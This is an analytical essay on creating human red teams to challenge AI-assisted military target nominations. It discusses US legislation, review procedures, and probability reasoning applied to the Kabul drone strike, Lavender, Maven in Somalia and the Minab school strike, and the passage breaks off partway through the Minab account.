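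The Senate Armed Services Committee based its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's version would require systems to let human operators supervise and intervene, and to keep records of target selection data and logic. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Just Security reports that personnel would be trained on their ability to question and override a system's output. These measures, particularly the records, would give a red team useful material, but they leave it to the operator to question the output.

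The House version would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software for operational planning and target development. The directive would then cover target-generation systems even though a human approves each target. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

As these accounts describe them, none of the six Senate bills or the two versions of the defence bill requires a separate team to challenge nominations. Just Security also finds that the proposals do not address the risks AI can introduce before the decision to attack, or the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. The case for a red team is strongest under those conditions.

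The defence bill has no final text yet. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's version failed that month, and the bill had not moved as of 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and work starts again under Democratic committee leaders.

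### Red-teaming the software is a different job

Many of these proposals require testing, and people often call adversarial testing of an AI model "red-teaming" too. Before a command uses a model, testers might give it images of snow-covered vehicles or manipulated images to find out how it fails. Gillibrand's bill would require realistic testing before deployment, under adversarial conditions where feasible, and Schiff's would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence.

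The testers produce a general finding about the system, such as its error rate in bad weather, while a red team reviewing a list has to decide whether each nomination is wrong. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban certain autonomous weapons and allow the defence secretary to waive the ban only if their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. A system could meet that standard and still nominate the wrong building. Testing before deployment also cannot detect a record that goes out of date afterwards.

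Testing systems and reviewing their nominations should inform each other. If testers know that a model confuses water tankers with missile carriers, reviewers can look harder at every missile carrier it nominates. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake, they need to tell the developers. Review may become more important if testing weakens. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon office that would test systems under the Senate committee's text faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

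### Inside or outside the targeting staff

Said wanted his doubter in the strike cell, for good reasons. Someone who sits with the analysts hears their informal doubts, knows which sources they distrust and can raise a question in seconds. An outsider may misunderstand the file and waste time on objections that an analyst could have answered in person.

However, a person who works with the team all day comes to see the situation as the team does, and may depend on its leaders for their next posting. If the head of operations, who typically validates targets, also wrote the red team's performance reports, its members would be objecting to targets that their own boss wanted to approve.

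A separate red team reporting to another officer avoids some of this pressure, but it would add little if, like the existing quality-control reviewers, it only checked whether the file was complete.

The most promising arrangement is to seat the red team with the targeting staff but under a different chain of command, such as one reporting to the deputy commander or chief of staff. That officer would write the members' performance reports, and the head of operations could not reassign them. If the deputy commander led the coordination board, the chief of staff would be the better choice, because the board also has an interest in getting targets approved. Rotating members between the red team and ordinary targeting work would keep their skills current, though they might hesitate to annoy colleagues they will soon rejoin.

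A small headquarters may be unable to form a separate red team. The Pentagon's proposed definition allowed for improvised red teams at lower levels, and an officer borrowed from another section for the day would at least not have helped build the case for the target.

### The same evidence or separate sources

A red team could review only what the targeting staff already has. This is quicker, keeps sensitive sources within a small group and is enough to find some mistakes. In the Kabul case, Said thought someone could usefully have questioned the meaning of the footage the team was already watching. If a nomination depends on a man's phone habits, a reviewer needs no new intelligence to ask what else would explain them.

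This does not work when the evidence is faulty. A reviewer with only the warehouse file might notice the date on the depot record, but could not learn from it that the militia had left. The Dutch officer who held the red card over Hawija faced the same limit.

A red team could have separate sources without a second intelligence service. The 2022 plan provided for Civilian Environment Teams at the commands. Each might eventually include an intelligence analyst, a human terrain analyst (who studies the local population), a civil engineer and an urban planner. They would use intelligence, public information, and reports from civil society and foreign governments. The Pentagon also wanted to add information such as the locations of humanitarian organisations to the main target databases. A red team with access to the teams' work and these databases could check whether people who know about a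 town's schools and businesses agree with those who know about its militia.

Reviewers also need to see the original material behind the nomination. The card on a Maven screen is a summary, and a reviewer who sees only that cannot tell whether two supporting items came from the same report. The Senate committee's requirement for records of target selection data and logic would help. Gillibrand's bill would give accountable decision-makers access to the information they need to understand significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible", and it does not mention reviewers.

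Each additional person who can see a secret source might expose it. A command could limit this risk by clearing only some red-team members for the most sensitive material and letting them tell the others only whether a source is independent of the other sources. If even the cleared members could not see the source, they should record that they could not check the claim, as vetting agencies must, and the approving officer should not treat the lack of an objection as agreement.

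### Advice, hold or veto

A red team needs to know whether its objection to a nomination counts as advice, a hold or a veto. These powers differ most when nobody answers the objection.

| Power | If nobody answers the objection | If the commander disagrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The nomination goes forward | The strike can go ahead | A busy staff can ignore the objection |
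| Hold | The nomination waits | An authorised officer answers the objection and lifts the hold | Too many holds, or slow answers, can stall the list |
| Veto | The nomination stays off the list | The commander must drop the target or appeal to a higher headquarters | The team can block an operation without answering for the result |

Commanders are responsible for an attack and need the freedom to decide, which favors a red team that only advises. Advice also causes the least delay, and a respected adviser can have great influence. But staffs already get advice through vetting, and the Minab school strike suggests how it can fail. According to Just Security, recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, although the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation. A hold in the target database would have shown the analyst's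 warning, which sat in a separate tool, to the people approving the target if they had not seen it, and obliged them to answer it if they had.

A commander who is determined to strike will simply lift the red team's hold, which is the main argument for giving the team a veto. But a veto has drawbacks. Reviewers study the evidence for a target and may know little about the danger of leaving it alone, for example when a missile launcher is about to fire on a town. Commanders would also put pressure on a team with a veto, and might staff it with people unlikely to use it. Members might keep a reasonable suspicion to themselves because raising it would block the strike outright.

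A hold seems the better choice for most targets because a nomination that nobody has time to defend does not go forward. The reviewer can also object on reasonable suspicion, since a good answer will lift the hold.

Each hold should state what might be wrong with the nomination and what evidence would settle the question. If reviewers could stop a nomination just by writing "insufficient evidence", they would soon bring the list to a halt, and the staff would learn to release holds without reading them. The staff should have a deadline to reply, and if they miss it, the objection should go to a more senior officer while the target stays on hold.

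Urgent targets are harder to review. A two-day hold is too long for a launcher that will move in 20 minutes, so the objection would have to go straight to the officer approving the strike, who would answer it aloud while someone recorded the answer. Commanders would probably also want an exemption for self-defence. A broad one would cover the Kabul strike, the self-defence strike that prompted the proposal. US forces had followed the car for about eight hours, long enough for someone to object and someone else to reply. An exemption limited to attacks already under way would protect troops under fire without covering a car that staff have been watching for hours.

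### Who can lift a hold, and in what form

The officer who validates targets is a more sensible choice to lift a hold than the analyst who proposed the target, since that officer already judges targets' purpose and legality. If the analyst could lift it, the hold would be little more than a reminder. But the validating officer may have already approved the target and may be under pressure to fill the list.

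A command could instead send every disputed target to a higher level, as US doctrine already requires when the expected civilian harm exceeds the theatre limit. But if reviewers place many holds, senior officers will fall behind and start approving targets they have barely read. As a compromise, the validating officer could resolve ordinary disputes and send up those that concern a home, a school or another normally civilian place. The red team's chief should also be able to appeal to the commander when an answer seems inadequate.

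The officer should give the reason in writing, partly because this takes longer than clicking "accept". A sentence or two would usually be enough. Investigators could later see what the officer knew. Several of the Senate bills would preserve records, but Just Security notes that they give little guidance on what information staff must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI. Objections and the answers to them are obvious things to keep.

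Officers who fear an investigation may write defensively, copying phrases that lawyers have approved, and some may stop recording real doubts. Reviewers may also fear blame for objections they failed to raise. A command can reduce these problems by using short forms and treating reasonable objections that prove wrong as a normal part of the job, but it cannot eliminate them.

The content of the reason matters more than its length. "High-priority target" does not answer an objection that a building is a school or a house. A target's military value can justify some incidental harm to civilians once staff have established that the target is military, but it is not evidence of what the building is. When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I favours treating the building as civilian. Urgency can limit how much staff can check, so an officer may explain why no further check was possible, but must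 still say why the existing evidence is good enough.

Some objections require the officer to weigh the expected harm against the value of destroying the target. A question about the amount of explosive in the Hawija factory would have been one. If the form let the reviewer mark whether an objection concerns the target's status or the expected harm, it would be easier to spot an answer that addresses the wrong one.

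### When a target enters the list or just before the strike

Reviewers who review a target when it enters the list have time to search an archive, ask an agency to check its reports or wait for a new photograph. If they find a mistake, staff can correct the record before anyone plans an attack around it. Early review also avoids the disruption of removing a target from a list the commander has already approved.

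The drawback is that targets can change after the review. A house that was a command post may have a family in it by the day of the strike. Reviewers may also spend hours on targets that no one ever attacks.

A review just before the strike uses the latest evidence and covers only targets that forces are about to hit. But by then the aircraft may be in the air, the planners have spent days on the work and everyone is waiting, so an objection needs to be very clear to succeed. There may be no time to ask another agency a question, and reviewers may have only the picture on the screen to go on.

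The US system already validates targets twice, so a red team could do the same. It would do a full review when a target is first nominated for the target list, and a short one when the target is added to the list of targets to attack. In the second, the team would check what has changed since the first, whether the intelligence has passed its age limit, and whether any earlier objection rested on an assumption that is no longer true. This is less work than two full reviews, but the first review must leave a record that someone else can understand quickly.

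When a target appears at short notice, there is no earlier review to build on, so Said's original idea of one person in the strike cell is probably the only practical form of red team. A link to the main team would help that person, because the team could search the databases while the crew kept watching the target.

### One objection, from filing to decision

The grain warehouse is an example of how this could work. The people, times and findings below are invented, and the procedure assumes a red team that reports to the chief of staff, has its own access to the databases and can place holds.

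On Monday morning a reviewer opens the nomination. She starts with the source of each item, and finds that only the agency's record, now four years old, says anything about weapons. The lorries and the nearby phone would fit a depot, but they would also fit a business in a town where a militia member happens to live. She files an objection with three entries:

- **What the file claims:** the building is a militia arms depot.
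- **What may be wrong:** nothing recent shows weapons or militia control, and the lorries have ordinary explanations.
- **What would settle it:** evidence from the past month that does not come from the original record.

She marks it as an objection about the building's status and places a hold. The nomination's card stays where it is on the board, and the objection goes to both the analyst who prepared the nomination and the officer who will validate it. The analyst has until Tuesday evening to reply.

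The analyst replies on Monday afternoon with a photograph taken the day before, which shows the same roof and three covered lorries. He adds that the agency still lists the site as a depot. The reviewer keeps the hold because the photograph fits either account of the building and the agency has only repeated its own record. The analyst is annoyed, because he has 30 other nominations to finish and his reply would have passed quality control.

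The reviewer and the analyst agree on what to look for. The reviewer asks the Civilian Environment Team about the address, and the analyst requests a short drone flight and a search for recent militia communications about the site. By Tuesday evening, the team has found a grain merchant's listing at the address, dated last year. The drone has filmed workers loading sacks. The signals agency has found no militia messages that mention the building since the year after the original report.

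The warehouse could still hold weapons. A militia could hide rifles under sacks of grain, and its members might have stopped discussing the place on the phone. But the evidence that made the building a target is now old and unsupported, and several independent sources point to civilian use. On Wednesday morning the validating officer reads a one-page summary of the objection, both replies and the new findings. He rejects the nomination and writes that no current evidence shows military use.

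His decision also has to be recorded in the database, because the software may nominate the warehouse again next week if the depot code remains. The intelligence staff correct the function code, note the source of the correction and consider whether the site belongs on the no-strike list. The reviewer then searches for other nominations that rely on the agency's reports from the same period, since the militia may have left more than one building.

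If the signals agency had found a message from the previous week about collecting rockets from the warehouse, and a second source had confirmed it, the reviewer would probably have withdrawn her objection. If she had not, the officer could have lifted the hold and cited the two reports. The two-day delay would still have been useful, because the drone footage showed workers in the yard, and the planners would have had to estimate the harm to them before choosing a weapon and a time.

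The case is hardest when no new evidence arrives. The drone is needed elsewhere, the signals agency is too busy to search and the deadline passes. If the red team can only advise, the warehouse will probably stay on the list, since nobody has disproved the record. If it can place a hold, its objection goes to a more senior officer, who has to decide whether a four-year-old report is enough to bomb a building that may belong to a grain merchant.

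## Testing whether the target is who or what the list says

A reviewer who tests an identification starts from the possibility that it is wrong, and works through four steps:

1. List the innocent explanations for the evidence in the file.
2. Estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if an innocent explanation were true, and how likely if the nomination were right.
3. Give little weight to evidence that fits both about equally well.
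4. Name an observation that would settle the matter, and ask for it.

The method resembles analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from collecting only evidence that supported the answer they already favoured.

The innocent explanations a reviewer considers depend on how the mistake might have happened. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the US research organisation CNA, distinguishes misperception from misassociation. In a misperception, forces take civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. In an example from Lewis (2018), troops mistook Afghan girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In a misassociation, the information about a real target is correct but someone attaches it to the wrong person or place, as when a drone crew following a fighter's car loses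 it in traffic and starts following a similar one. A reviewer who suspects misperception asks what else would look like this, while one who suspects misassociation asks how anyone knows that this is the car the report was about.

A second look is sometimes enough to correct a misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that troops often used and suspected a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to a different angle and saw two children digging. A crew can also have the decisive information and not use it. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's combat system displayed it with the symbol for a fighter jet. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that the crew had contrary data, including that a fighter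 is half the size of a passenger plane.

### The Kabul strike, item by item

The strike that killed Zemerai Ahmadi and nine members of his family began when US forces linked intelligence to the wrong car, and they then misread what they saw. A US strike cell in Qatar had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla and a building linked to Islamic State. It settled on Ahmadi's car and watched it for eight hours. Lieutenant General Said told reporters that the intelligence was probably not what failed. He blamed the inference that it referred to that house and that car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he also said US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for.

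Once the cell was watching the wrong man, it read his working day as preparation for an attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes the signs it relied on. Ahmadi drove a Corolla, the most common car in Afghanistan. His boss handed him a laptop bag, and the airport bomber had used a computer bag three days earlier. The cell thought the large containers he loaded held explosives, but he had filled them with water because the supply at his home was unreliable. He also stopped at the office of the aid organisation he worked for, which the cell did not recognise.

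The table shows how a reviewer might have set out these items while the car was still moving. The percentages are illustrative and do not come from the investigation. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the item if the driver is an attacker, divided by the chance of seeing it if he is an ordinary driver in Kabul. A ratio of 1 favors neither explanation, and a ratio below 1 counts against the nomination.

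| Item | Chance if he is an attacker | Chance if he is an ordinary driver | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives a white Corolla | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Stops at the suspected building | 80% | 10% | 8, or 1 if it is the wrong building |
| Receives a laptop bag | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Loads large containers | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Stops at an aid organisation's office | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

To combine the items, the reviewer multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn. Suppose that any of 1,000 cars in that part of the city could have been the one in the intelligence, so the odds against Ahmadi's car start at 999 to 1. The first four ratios multiply to 72 (3 × 8 × 1.5 × 2), which raises the probability that he is an attacker to about 7%. Four matching details could easily make a tired team feel certain, but on these figures the team would be wrong about 93% of the time.

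If the cell has the wrong building, the product drops to 9 and the probability to just under 1%. Adding the stop at the aid office divides the odds by ten again, to about one in a thousand, so the car is then about as suspect as any other car in the area.

The starting odds matter as much as anything in the table. Said referred to classified intelligence that supported his account, and the cell may have had good reasons to narrow the search. If only 20 cars had been possible, the first four items would give a probability of 79%, and some officers would defend a strike on that basis. Adding the wrong building would lower it to 32%, and adding the aid office as well would lower it to under 5%. So even on assumptions that favour the cell, the case depended on whether this was the right building and what the office was.

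Those questions were also the easiest to answer. The aid organisation was registered with the US Agency for International Development, so its address was presumably on file somewhere in the US government. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that nobody looked because American forces treat a visit to a suspected threat location as part of the case for a target, but had no matching process for finding places that suggest a person is harmless. Checking the building was harder, because the cell would have had to go back to whoever supplied the intelligence. Even after the strike, the military did not know where the real building was, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Just Security.

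Said thought eight hours was too short for the careful analysis that would have caught the mistake, and the cell was following several threats and vehicles at once. Those conditions excuse much of the error, but they don't explain the failure to identify the aid office, since looking up an address takes minutes.

Doing this with numbers has problems. Nobody knows what share of innocent drivers in Kabul carry large containers, and a reviewer who wants to stop a strike can skew the figures as easily as an analyst who wants one. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the items are independent under each explanation. For a man going home from the office, picking up a bag and loading water are parts of the same trip, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. In most live reviews, marking each item as fitting the hostile explanation better, the innocent one better, or both about equally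 would probably work better. A colleague who has not seen the nomination could also describe the footage first. Someone who did not know that the cell was expecting a car bomb might well have written "man fills water containers".

The original mistake in Kabul led to two more. The cell saw a man in the courtyard and judged him a combatant because he was with Ahmadi. The man was Ahmadi's cousin and had worked as a contractor for the US military. His presence added no evidence, since it was suspicious only if Ahmadi was. After the missile hit, officials reported secondary explosions and took them as proof that the car had carried explosives. Said later concluded that the missile had probably set off a gas tank. Just Security asks whether exploding gas tanks had passed for confirmation in earlier strikes. If they had, the military's record of successful strikes would be a poor guide to how often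 its identifications were right.

### Traits that stand in for membership

In Kabul, a reviewer could have checked one car and one man. When software nominates people because they share traits with known fighters, the reviewer's task changes, because the mistake may be in the choice of traits. The case with the most public detail is Lavender, an Israeli system. The army and its own officers disagree about what it is.

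*+972 Magazine* quoted a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which gave examples of traits that could raise a person's score in a system of this kind, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving address often. All three have ordinary explanations. WhatsApp groups connect neighbours, relatives and parents at the same school. The war drove most of Gaza's people from their homes, so a new address, which might once have been unusual among civilians, became normal. A trait's likelihood ratio can therefore fall sharply in a few weeks even if the software does not change.

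In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the US research group AI Now Institute, also said that such models try to find patterns that may not exist. She said that being in a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member should not be a death sentence, but in her view it was one in practice.

The officers who spoke to *+972* said Lavender sometimes mistook police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives for fighters because their communication patterns were similar. They said it also sometimes confused fighters with people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. For a namesake or a second-hand phone, a reviewer would need to check whether the records belong to the man on the list. For a police officer whose records are his own, the reviewer would need to check whether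 police officers in general communicate like fighters.

Defense One gives the error rate that *+972* reported as close to 10%. According to the officers, staff got this figure early in the war by checking several hundred randomly chosen names by hand. Random sampling was the right method, but the value of the result depends on what the staff checked the names against. If they used the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated its mistakes, and the true rate would be higher.

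The Israeli military maintains that Lavender is a database and does not identify militants. On that account, the 10% would be the share of entries that were wrong, which an analyst should later have caught. On the officers' account, it would be close to the share of people the system put forward for attack who were wrongly identified. No independent check of either account is public.

### What an error rate means in a large population

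People use "error rate" to mean either the share of civilians whom a system wrongly flags or the share of flagged names that are wrong, and the two can be very different.

If a territory has one million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, and the system flags 80% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, it lists 16,000 fighters (80% of 20,000) and 9,800 civilians (1% of 980,000). Despite the low error rate for civilians, 38% of the names on the list are wrong, because there are 49 civilians for every fighter.

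The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Invented case | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 fighters; flags 80% of fighters and 1% of civilians | 16,000 | 9,800 | 38% |
| Lower threshold: flags 90% of fighters and 3% of civilians | 18,000 | 29,400 | 62% |
| Only 2,000 fighters; flags 80% of fighters and 1% of civilians | 1,600 | 9,980 | 86% |

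A commander who runs short of names and lowers the threshold adds 2,000 fighters and almost 20,000 civilians to the list. Using the same software in a district with fewer fighters reduces the list's accuracy even more, although the software performs just as well on any one person.

The calculation is the same as in the Kabul table. Fighters are 80 times as likely as civilians to be flagged, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 80, ten times that of the best item of evidence against Ahmadi. But the starting odds are 49 to 1 against a person being a fighter, so the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are only 80 to 49. That is a 62% chance, which matches the share of correct names on the first list. A system that finds 80% of fighters in this invented territory would have to flag fewer than two in every thousand civilians for only a tenth of its names to be wrong, the error rate *+972*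 reported for Lavender.

The check that the officers described, confirming that the person was a man, would help somewhat. If half of the 9,800 wrongly flagged civilians were women, the check would remove those 4,900 and lower the share wrongly flagged to 23%. But if the civilians were flagged by traits that pick out drivers or policemen, most would be men, and the check would remove very few.

Defenders of these systems reply that nobody should attack a person because of a score alone, and the IDF says that its rules forbid doing so. The analyst must then find other evidence. To be 95% sure of a name on the first list in the table, the analyst would need new evidence about 12 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. A reliable sighting of the man at a militia firing position might be enough. A second phone record probably would not, since the score already reflects his phone habits.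 Without such evidence, there is a 38% chance that he is a civilian, which is plainly enough doubt that Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat him as one.

### How to find a bad signature

A reviewer could reread all 25,800 files on the first list without discovering that 9,800 of them are wrong. A delivery driver might use the same garage as militia drivers and phone some of the same people. His file would be accurate, but it would look like a militia driver's because the software selected both men for those traits. Neither file records how many other people in town use the garage, which is the fact that would expose the problem. Reading hundreds of similar files may even make a reviewer more confident, as the pattern starts to look familiar.

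A red team can check whether the names are right by investigating a random sample of them, using evidence that the software did not use. It might draw 200 names and look for each person in employment records, informant reports, video and the Civilian Environment Team's local information. Suppose it confirms 110 as fighters, finds that 50 are civilians and cannot decide about 40. Between 25% and 45% of the sampled names are then wrong, depending on the undecided cases, and sampling error adds about six or seven points of uncertainty on either side. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the list is not 90% right. A staff that counted the 40 undecided names as correct without saying so would report 25% and understate the problem.

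The red team can also score people it already has good reason to think are civilians. Suppose it has a list of 5,000 teachers, clinic staff and municipal workers. A system that flags 1% of civilians should flag about 50 of them. If it flags 400, the signature is unreliable for people of that kind, and the team has learned this without any field investigation. The list will not represent the whole population, and a few people on it may be fighters, but neither weakness could explain eight times the expected number of flags.

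Reports written after a strike are unsuitable for testing a target because they may not be independent of the original identification. In Kabul, the people who believed the target was valid also interpreted the explosion. The sample should also come from the end of the process. Khlaaf told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain several algorithms together, each with its own flaws, which feed into one another. If one program proposes a name and another finds the man's location, testing only the names will miss cases in which the second program directs the aircraft to his brother.

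Once a sample has exposed a bad trait, the red team should tell the developers and place a hold on every nomination that would fall below the threshold without that trait, rather than object to nominations one at a time. It should also repeat the test whenever the threshold moves or the population's habits change sharply, for example after an evacuation order. The test takes considerable time. If each name took one analyst a day, 200 names would take 200 working days. But the result applies to the whole list, whereas rereading a file can help only with that file, and in the driver's case it would not have done even that.

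### How often forces attack the wrong people

The most widely quoted figure comes from CNA. In a 2022 study, Lewis and Ilachinski report that when US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan, they had misidentified civilians as valid targets in about half the cases. In the other cases, forces had identified the target correctly and the harm was collateral damage. Lewis wrote in 2018 that misidentification caused about half of the *casualties*, while the 2022 study and Crootof refer to half of the *incidents*. The two proportions can differ because one air strike can kill more people than a dozen shootings at checkpoints. The claim about incidents is explained more fully.

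CNA's analysts reconstructed individual incidents from military operational records, adding public and civil society information where they could get it. They had developed the technique to study friendly fire. Their collection has grown to about 2,000 incidents from several wars, but the figure of one half concerns Afghanistan alone. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Pentagon lessons-learned paper that Lewis wrote, says that reliable numbers for Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war.

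For a red team, the main limitation of the CNA figure is that it describes how civilians came to harm, not the share of listed targets that were wrong. Many of the incidents involved soldiers making quick decisions on the ground. Neither the troops who saw the girls with sickles nor a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter was working from a target list. Afghan insurgents also wore no uniforms. The Pentagon paper notes that forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq could identify the enemy more easily because the Iraqi army wore uniforms and generally stayed away from civilian areas. A campaign against fixed sites in Iran may produce fewer mistaken identities like those in Afghanistan and more errors from old records.

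The finding shows that a military can misunderstand its own mistakes. Between 2006 and 2008, commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian deaths, assuming that the victims had been near valid targets, but incidents kept rising. After analysts studied the causes and commanders changed their guidance, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. Several changes happened together, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from better identification. According to the Pentagon paper, the changes did not appear to reduce mission effectiveness or increase friendly casualties.

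Public evidence about software is much thinner. Early versions of Maven performed worse than the 60% figure for a later version suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book, reports that the first models identified objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. *Point, click, destroy* describes algorithms that labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

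The software improved, and it can do some things better than people. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the developers ran Maven on the same video, it found him in under a second. This is useful, and Lewis and Ilachinski list alerts about civilians entering the target area among the most promising uses of AI. But the case shows only that Maven could detect a person. The Pentagon's comparison of Maven with human analysts, in which the humans did better, also tested object recognition, so neither result measures how often people or machines correctly judge that a person is a fighter.

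An accuracy figure for detection also does not translate directly into a share of wrong nominations, because it can include objects the software missed. Crootof recounts a US military research test in which eight Marines somersaulted, hid under a cardboard box or imitated a fir tree to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. A red team will not see this kind of failure, because a target the software misses never reaches the list.

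The most recent attempt to measure the effect of targeting software on civilians came out on 18 November 2026, from The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers:

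| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths follows from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but with numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

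Maven was also one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Intercept itself says that other factors contributed and that drawing firm conclusions is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The count also does not separate misidentification from collateral damage.

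Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures do not support that claim, nor do they show that Maven caused the extra deaths. Greater use of the software, which is meant to find more targets faster, could have led to more strikes, but so could the looser rules. The Pentagon would have to say which nominations came from the software to settle the question. It has occasionally commented on single cases. US Central Command told Airwars and The Independent that nothing indicated AI was used to target a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

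For Syria, the study describes one incident and makes no comparison. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly found a vehicle 300 metres from the raid, but fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi would have been on that road and so would local residents, so the vehicle's presence fits both explanations.

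## Testing whether the intelligence is current and the site is still military

A building stays where it is, so reviewers usually have more time to examine it than the ground commander at Barisha had for a moving vehicle. The drawback is that a description of the building can sit in a database for years while the people inside change. For a fixed site, a red team needs answers to four questions:

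1. When did someone last confirm each item of evidence, and how?
2. What has changed at the site since then?
3. Who uses each building now?
4. Does any source outside the targeting database disagree with the record?

Reviewers should ask for the date of each item in a target folder, because one folder can hold a photograph from last week, coordinates from last year and a function code from 2014. The building is a target because of its function code, so the age of that code matters most. A reviewer compares an image from around the time of the original classification with a recent one, looking for changes such as new walls and gates, missing guard posts, fresh paint or a playground. Even if nothing has visibly changed, the site may no longer be military, since a new tenant can move in without altering the building, as the grain merchant did in the invented warehouse case.

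The question of who uses a site applies to each building separately, because one compound can have several occupants. Outside sources might include another agency's archive, a public map, a charity's list of clinics or a diplomat who has been there.

### Why a recent review date proves little

A record has at least three dates: when someone observed the site, when an analyst wrote the assessment, and when somebody last reviewed the record. A reviewer can update the review date by correcting a coordinate, filling an empty field or attaching a new photograph, without finding out who occupies the site. Any age limit a headquarters sets for intelligence should therefore run from the last observation of the site's use, because a record may never expire if the limit restarts with every review.

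Two reviews recorded with the same date can leave very different chances that an entry is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of listed sites pass from military to civilian use each year. After ten years, about 26% of the original entries would be wrong (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If an analyst checks an entry against new evidence that would reveal a change of use 80% of the time, and finds no change, the chance that the entry is wrong falls to about 7%. If the analyst mostly rereads the file, and would notice a change only 5% of the time, finding no change lowers the chance only to about 25%.

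### The strike on the school in Minab

The military label on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was once correct. The building used to be part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

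Commercial satellite images suggest that the separating walls and entrances were complete by 2017, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and rows for morning assembly. Archived copies of the school's website place it next to a Revolutionary Guards compound, according to *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, which Stewart and Ali wrote for Reuters a few days after the strike.

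Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran and the first day of the war. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", so these were not stray missiles aimed at the base next door. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the advocacy outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's finding that a first munition struck the lower floor and a second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

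Accounts of the attack differ in ways that affect the legal questions. Bloomberg counts two missiles and Just Security three, while the UN mission found a total of seven detonation points at the school and the base. The mission describes a brief interval between the two hits on the school, but a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart. A gap that long might have given someone time to see children leaving and cancel the second strike, as the duty to suspend a mistaken attack would have required.

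The death toll is also uncertain, and the United States has not confirmed one:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said within days that 150 students had died.
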